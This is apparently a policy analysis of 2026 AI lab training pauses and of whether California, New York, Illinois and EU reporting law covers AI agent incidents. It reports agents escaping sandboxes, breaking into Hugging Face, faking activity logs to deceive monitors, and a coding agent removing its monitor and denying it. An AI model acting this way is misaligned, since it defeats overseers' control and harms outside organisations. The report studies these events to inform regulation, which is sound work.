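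OpenAI's version has better support. The company gave its reason in the incident report and repeated it in October, whereas the AP account relies on the order of two announcements and quotes nobody at OpenAI linking them. Still, up to five days passed between the stopped run and the decision to halt everything else. OpenAI was reviewing the government cases in the same period, and they may have made it more willing to widen the pause, though only the timing suggests this.

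The questions to the chatbot did little harm, but they alarmed OpenAI because they contradicted its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI had assumed in that argument that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, they took five times as long as the August rule allowed.

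OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its "most capable models", which it did not name. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. It also permanently stopped training the affected model, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the agent's actions.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. That counts from 20 September, when only one run had stopped. The wider halt began later, by 25 September, so it may have lasted only six days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but this looks like a slip, because 11 days before the restart was 20 September.

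### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October and explained the restart in a post on 23 October. Much of the change to training without the internet came before the pause, according to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The model that reached the chatbot on 20 September had escaped from an "offline world", a stored copy of the web in which agents can practise browsing. OpenAI had already decided to keep such models offline but had failed to enforce that decision. Many news reports presented training without the internet as the new policy, including Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, which described the company as having begun to cut off access.

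OpenAI used the pause to test and better enforce the isolation of its systems. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few connections to outside services for purposes such as logging and authentication. It now had teams of agents, running on its strongest cyber models, look for ways out. The agents gained limited internet access through vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. They also found ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated systems. OpenAI fixed what it could, tightened its network restrictions and told the makers of the affected software.

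OpenAI found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect, and on 20 September detection had not been enough to stop the run promptly. The company has since set a stricter standard. In a passage quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI says that the boundary around an agent must hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach it.

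METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks, that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Singh's brief report does not indicate how serious the flaws were, but outsiders found them after a large internal search, which is a good argument for bringing in outsiders before a restart. The two cases of coding agents disabling safety alerts or a monitor, on 3 and 6 October, occurred within a week of the restart. The offline rule would not have prevented them because neither was a training run, but internal use was one of the activities OpenAI had just decided to resume.

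The offline rule has no fixed end date. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI had said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision concerned release and did not in itself halt training or internal use. To OpenAI's credit, the reported reason was a test result rather than harm to an outsider.

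### What the companies had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles increasingly capable models, once committed the company to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Version 3.0 withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was concerned about what would happen if one developer stopped and others carried on. Even its own policy therefore did not require its summer pauses.

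Anthropic's pauses also contrasted oddly with its public position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Yet Anthropic was probably holding back its higher-risk training environments at about that time, or had only just restarted them. The two positions are compatible, because a company can halt some training environments without pausing a model. But a reader in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had stopped any training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) corrected that impression two weeks later.

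OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets safeguards according to what a model can do. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the restrictions on Astra followed from the framework. The other halts were reactions to something an agent had done. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

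In September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a frontier training run. A company would have to argue that a run was safe before starting it, rather than, as is usual, halting it once something had gone wrong. OpenAI had a safety case for the run in the chatbot incident, but one of its main assumptions was false. Because the assumption was explicit, the company knew which part of its argument had failed and what it had to repair. It now includes intensive red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. As long as OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety cases, though, they improve its internal procedure without imposing an outside constraint.

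### Is there a norm?

Pausing would be a norm if developers agreed on what should trigger a pause and expected one another to comply. There is some sign of a shared trigger, since both companies halted tests and part of their training after discovering that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Beyond such break-ins, there is little sign of one. After the visa applications, Anthropic cut internet access for its evaluations but kept testing. OpenAI's broadest pause followed an incident with almost no outside effect, and the company has not cited the thousands of edits to a German wiki as the trigger for any of its pauses.

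There is less evidence that companies were expected to comply with a norm of pausing. Axios's August report treated the pause as a competitive move and observed that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. If a norm had existed, the company that seemed to be carrying on would have had to explain why. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, but only OpenAI and Anthropic announced halts to training and testing.

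Anthropic does not claim that a norm exists either. It distinguishes pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which needs coordination with government and a way to verify it. It describes its own pauses as pacing within a company and wants a mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible. In its later assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic again supported a coordinated and verifiable approach. OpenAI wrote in August of "pacing capabilities when needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when pacing is needed. The pauses are best understood as separate choices by two companies under similar pressure.

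Keeping models offline is closer to a common practice. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's October post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would improve safety enough to justify the burden on a company that did it alone. That objection is weaker when a main competitor accepts similar limits, but either company can lift its restrictions at any time.

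### Restraint or repair?

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from cases where a company dropped or delayed work it wanted to do before an outsider had suffered serious harm. Anthropic discarded training in February over signs that a model was gaming its scoring. OpenAI abandoned a model in September after a trivial exchange with a chatbot, and shelved a product over test results. It also kept its largest training run on hold after resuming other training because it wanted more evidence that its models would behave.

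Much of the rest looks like repair. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has to fix what allowed it before carrying on, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations and OpenAI's immediate halt to tool-using work in its research clusters both fit that description. Lawmakers and experts also wanted both companies to slow down. The delays were short. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and announced in the same post that it planned to make the model available soon.

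The pauses are therefore good evidence that these companies will stop to fix a failure, but much weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind a competitor. Every pause with known dates lasted less than six weeks, so rivals had little time to gain much of an advantage. Even the evidence that work stopped comes largely from the companies' own statements, because neither has described an arrangement that let an outsider confirm which runs were idle.

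## Why did California's reporting law not cover the Hugging Face break-in?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The agency that receives the reports says the Hugging Face break-in was not one. Most of the law's definition covers only events that kill or injure people or cause enormous damage, and the break-in did neither. But one clause, about models that deceive their developer, requires no actual harm. The case for applying it to the break-in is better than the agency's public statements suggest.

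### Who must report, and how quickly?

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies. OpenAI is one of these.

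A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply whether or not the model has been released, so the break-in was not outside the law just because one of the models behind it was unreleased.

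Both deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic would not have missed either one by taking three months to find the earliest of its break-ins, even if that incident had been reportable.

The reports go to the agency and are exempt from California's public records law, although the agency or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 the agency must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form. If OpenAI had reported the break-in and said nothing publicly, Californians might have learned of it only as part of that combined summary. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, as any member of the public can, but the agency is required to review only those from developers.

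### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The law covers four kinds of incident. Model weights, mentioned in the first row below, are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Kind of incident | What must also result or be shown | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury, and no sign that anyone took OpenAI's weights |
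| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm on a catastrophic scale | Real harm, but far too little |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the things the law lists: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or an act that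 would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

The agents' conduct fits this list well, since they evaded OpenAI's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. But the theft from Hugging Face, mainly of code and credentials, caused far less than $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards that figure, because the law excludes lost equity value. Although the point is arguable, smaller harms from the same sort of event do not seem to count either, because a risk defined by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has not materialised until something on that scale happens.

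### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers rely on logs to see what their models have done, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique aimed at monitoring. Much of the agents' other conduct fits the clause less well. They left their test environment by exploiting a flaw in an internal service, which defeats a control but does not in itself deceive anyone. They also deceived Hugging Face by using stolen credentials, but the clause covers only deception of the developer.

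The clause does not apply if the deception happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because the agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on the targets in the test, not deception of the developer, and a model's cheating does not change what the test was designed to elicit.

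KQED also describes a test that fits the exception much better. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off system and contact the researcher. The test required Mythos to get past the developer's controls, and any deception it used to do so would have been part of what the researcher was looking for.

OpenAI could reply that in a hacking test, a model is supposed to defeat any security it meets, including OpenAI's own. This would greatly widen the exception, since a model could then deceive its developer during any cyber evaluation without triggering a report, no matter how far it had strayed from the task. OpenAI also traces the trouble to a training run in May, which is not an evaluation.

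Another problem with KQED's summary of the law is that it leaves out the deception clause, the only part of the definition that the break-in might have met. KQED says that developers need to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but that covers only three of the four kinds of reportable incident.

### Had the risk of catastrophe increased?

The greatest obstacle is the final condition, which requires the deception to occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The conduct must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, even if none happens. The law does not specify what the increase is measured against or how large it must be to count as material.

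The break-in arguably met this condition. Around 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and got into a company with its own security team. The law lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe. If hundreds of agents can do this while falsifying their logs, their developer is less likely to stop them from attacking a target more important than a store of test answers.

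OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get those test answers, opened only five customer datasets and lost their access once Hugging Face noticed them. It might add that it already knew its models were good at hacking, so the break-in revealed an existing risk without increasing it. This last point is unpersuasive, because the clause concerns what the conduct demonstrates, and a developer can learn from an attack that it had underestimated a risk. The limited damage is a stronger defence, because breaking into one company and taking some credentials falls far short of causing $1 billion in losses, and it is not obvious that the faked logs brought such losses materially closer. A lawyer could argue this condition either way, and the break-in plausibly met the rest of the clause.

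If OpenAI did have to report, and discovered the deception when it identified its agents on 20 July, its deadline was 4 August. By then it had told the public about the break-in. A duty to report earlier signs would have been more useful. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, so a 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. But leaving notes for other agents probably does not count as deceiving the developer.

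An incident in October fits the clause better than the break-in does. An OpenAI coding agent removed its own monitor and then denied having done so. It was doing ordinary work rather than taking a test, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The only point open to dispute is whether the incident increased catastrophic risk, and the argument that it did is weaker than for the break-in because the agent did not attack anyone.

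### What did state officials say?

At an Assembly committee hearing on the break-in on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its account of the agents' behaviour 16 days later. The agency may have had private information, but there was much less public evidence about deception at the time of the hearing than there was later.

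The agency gave Mission Local a more general reason in a statement published in September. A spokesperson said the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible, because AI companies face phishing attempts and stolen passwords like everyone else, and the state would learn little about AI from reports of them. But this break-in was different because the developer's own models carried it out. Neither statement, as Mission Local reports them, explains how the agency read the deception clause.

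Deception has since become central to a case against OpenAI by another part of the state government. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as grounds for the suit. The allegation does not contradict Snow, because deception alone does not make an incident reportable, but it makes it harder for the state to treat the clause as irrelevant.

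Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and the law sets out no procedure for the agency to demand a report that a company has not filed. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The advocacy group ARI had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argued that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California did learn of the Hugging Face break-in from public announcements.

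### Duties that applied anyway

Some of SB 53's other duties applied whether or not the break-in was reportable. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. If OpenAI broke its own framework before or during the break-in, that would itself violate SB 53.

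Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state may therefore have known something about the risks of OpenAI's unreleased models before July, but outsiders cannot check because the summaries are confidential.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers public posts and official filings, but not every inaccuracy in a company's account of an incident. For instance, a wrong date for when staff noticed an intrusion would violate the ban only if it misled people about catastrophic risk or compliance.

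Employees can report problems that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

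Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. At OpenAI, for example, the responders who identified the message board on 27 June might qualify, because dealing with such risks could be part of their job. An engineer who came across the board while fixing a training run might not, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer.

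The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report critical safety incidents. For a company just large enough to face the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the break-in?

SB 53 was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

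Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because there were several ways to trigger the bill. He was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but he has a good argument based on its text. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The increase could come from a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or from a critical failure of technical controls. An incident did not have to involve deception, and the bill's definition had no exception for evaluations.

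The agents' escape and attack fit both of those descriptions. But OpenAI could have argued, much as it can under SB 53, that stealing test answers from Hugging Face did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in, though less certainly than Wiener suggests.

The bill's other provisions might have made more difference. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and obliged companies to take further measures against loss of control. An auditor could have asked why agents in separate runs could write to the same software. But an annual audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from the first notes to a break-in within two months. The shutdown requirement would have helped less, because OpenAI was able to stop the runs but did not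 recognise in time that it needed to.

In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The Hugging Face case offers little support for that objection, since the agents ran on the kind of model the vetoed bill was meant to cover. SB 53 has a similar focus.

### What did OpenAI ask California to change?

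On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a different bill, SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* misidentifies that bill as SB 53, which did not exist until January 2025. In August 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom warning against a patchwork of state rules and asking California to align with national standards.

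OpenAI's 2026 proposal would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets this definition, which might also cover some near-misses because it refers to what conduct "could" do. But the definition excludes much else that happened in 2026. The agents that made thousands of edits to a German wiki changed pages that anyone could edit, and the false murder tip in Philadelphia went through a public form, so neither involved confidential information. The definition would also exclude an agent that sabotaged another company's system without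 reading its data.

In the passages that Engadget quotes, OpenAI also asks for monitoring rather than reporting. Better monitoring would help developers find incidents sooner, but the state would not learn of them unless the Legislature changed the reporting duty too. SB 53 already covers models in training, but it did not cover the break-in because its definition of an incident is so demanding. OpenAI's proposal would fix that only if lawmakers used the new definition to decide what must be reported.

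### What has California changed since?

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*). In September Newsom signed two related bills, but both are about checking AI systems rather than reporting incidents. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. It is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. If an assessor invited by a developer discovered an incident, neither law would make that incident reportable.

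Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who is covered. The break-in did not have to be reported because of the definition of a critical safety incident, which the required annual recommendations do not cover.

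The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to implementing SB 53 in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to help lawmakers make better decisions later. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The guide rightly says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. One of the most informative incidents of 2026 produced no mandatory report, so the state had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

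Later that month, the administration recommended going further, with mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

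A shorter deadline alone would not have changed the Hugging Face case, because the incident fell outside the law's definition and so had no reporting deadline. OpenAI also publicly acknowledged its role the day after identifying its agents. Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents could make a difference, depending on how lawmakers define them.

The recommendations are not binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They need the Legislature's approval, and lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Until a bill passes, the definition that applied to OpenAI in July will still apply to any developer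 whose agents break into another company.

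## What must be reported under New York, Illinois and European Union law?

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. Both states copied California's definition of such an incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be just as hard to classify as one under their laws. The European Union's reporting duty has applied since August 2025 and covers less extreme harm, but it is unclear whether the duty applies to models that developers are still testing. Many of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

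### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This amendment replaced the Act's main provisions and dropped a test from the June 2025 version, under which an incident could be reportable if a model acted without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar test.

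The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, adopts California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the fourth, the deception clause, requires no actual harm. The bill also uses California's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. A loss of control that injures one person is therefore reportable, but one that costs another company $100 million is not unless it falls under the deception clause.

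The 72 hours can start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger should stop a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its determination. It could also matter when staff know something that their leaders do not, as happened at OpenAI in June, because facts known to a company's security responders probably count as facts the company has learned. But the Act joins the two triggers with "or", so a developer that was slow to decide could argue that it had 72 hours from its decision. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave the second trigger with almost no purpose.

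In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. A report must contain the same brief details as in California, and the developer may amend it later. New York also has California's 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, though the office may share them with other government bodies. The Act does not require the office to publish individual reports, but from January 2028 the office must give the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised, combined account of incidents each year. The Act also allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. The office could therefore demand fuller reports without new legislation, but it could not easily widen a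 definition written into the statute.

The Act applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, a limit that could matter a great deal for incidents during testing. A model on sale to New Yorkers is clearly covered. An unreleased model does not count as deployed, even if the developer has given it to an outside firm for evaluation, so the Act would cover it only if it was developed or operating at least partly in New York. An agent that broke into a server in Manhattan from a data centre in Texas might count as operating partly in New York, but the Act does not settle the point.

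The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large developers face this penalty.

### Illinois' SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems five days after the signing, so Illinois legislators adopted California's definition before they could consider how it applied to that case.

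The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident. Its deadline is also 72 hours, but it has only one trigger, which is when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. This avoids the ambiguity in New York's wording. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same.

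In Illinois, a developer must send its report to the attorney general as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, so that official learns of reported incidents directly. In New York, the office that receives reports only has to consider passing them on to the attorney general. Illinois sets the same maximum penalties as New York and also applies them only to large developers. Its reporting section has no equivalent of New York's condition about where a model is developed or used.

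The Act's more original provision is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which must describe how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report those incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would probably check whether a company looks for incidents as promised, but might not check whether it reported them to the state. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The public could learn more from that copy than from the incident reports, which are exempt from Illinois' freedom of information law. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is due by 1 January 2029.

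Both states would also let a developer satisfy their reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### What is a serious incident in the EU?

The EU's AI Act has a different starting point. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

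- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A provider here is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The "systemic risk" category covers the most capable models, and the Commission says they have few providers.

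None of the four kinds of harm in the EU definition has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. One person's serious illness could be enough, as could an unlawful use of personal data. CSIS concluded that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. That is correct about harm, but New York and Illinois also cover deception by a model. A developer there may have to report that a model deceived it even if no harm followed, provided that the model's conduct shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Article 3 of the EU law requires an actual harm or infringement.

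### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), sets four deadlines for an initial report.

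| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

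The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same range of 2 to 15 days.

If the five-day rule applied to the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by 25 July and Anthropic's report on the three organisations by 29 July. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its role by then, and Anthropic published its account on 30 July. The rule would not have shortened the roughly three months that Anthropic took to find its earliest case. The Code separately requires signatories to look for signs of serious incidents in sources such as media reports, social media posts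 and incident databases. Outside researchers found the edits to the German wiki through a similar search.

An initial report under the Code must contain considerably more than a state report. The company gives:

- the start and end dates, or its best estimate of them
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to the incident
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's role
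- the company's response so far and what it plans to do
- any action it recommends to the authorities

While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. It must add a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns found in monitoring after release, which may include data on near-misses, though a near-miss does not need its own report. A company may leave gaps in an early report if it records what it does not yet know. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

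### Does a cyberattack count without further harm?

The Code gives a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3 does not list such breaches among its four kinds of harm. This is the Code's most important uncertainty for the incidents of 2026, because several of them were break-ins without reported injuries.

The five-day rule can be read narrowly, to cover a breach only if it also causes one of the harms in Article 3, or broadly, to cover any serious breach. The Code's glossary supports the narrow reading, because it gives the AI Act's definition precedence over any competing interpretation. The separate deadline supports the broad reading, because it would otherwise add little: the 15-day rule would already cover a breach that seriously damaged property. So does the example of stolen model weights, since such a theft may do no immediate harm to anyone outside the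 company. Under the Code, measures are to be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which also favours the broad reading.

The narrow reading is probably right about what the Act itself requires, because a voluntary code cannot broaden a legal definition. But companies can promise more than the law requires, and a signatory that did not report a serious cyberattack would have trouble explaining why the Code mentions cyberattacks at all. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, and notes that this gives providers some leeway.

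### What signing changes, and what the Commission can do

A provider of a model with systemic risk has the duty in Article 55 whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives it a detailed way to demonstrate compliance and gives the AI Office a list of specific promises to check. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on an independent website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, says that a company that does not sign may show compliance by other means. Such a company would not be bound by the five-day deadline, but it would still have to show that it reported without undue delay. Signers can still face enforcement, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

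Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request information, require access to a model and order a recall. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, about a hundred times the most that New York or Illinois could seek for a single missing report.

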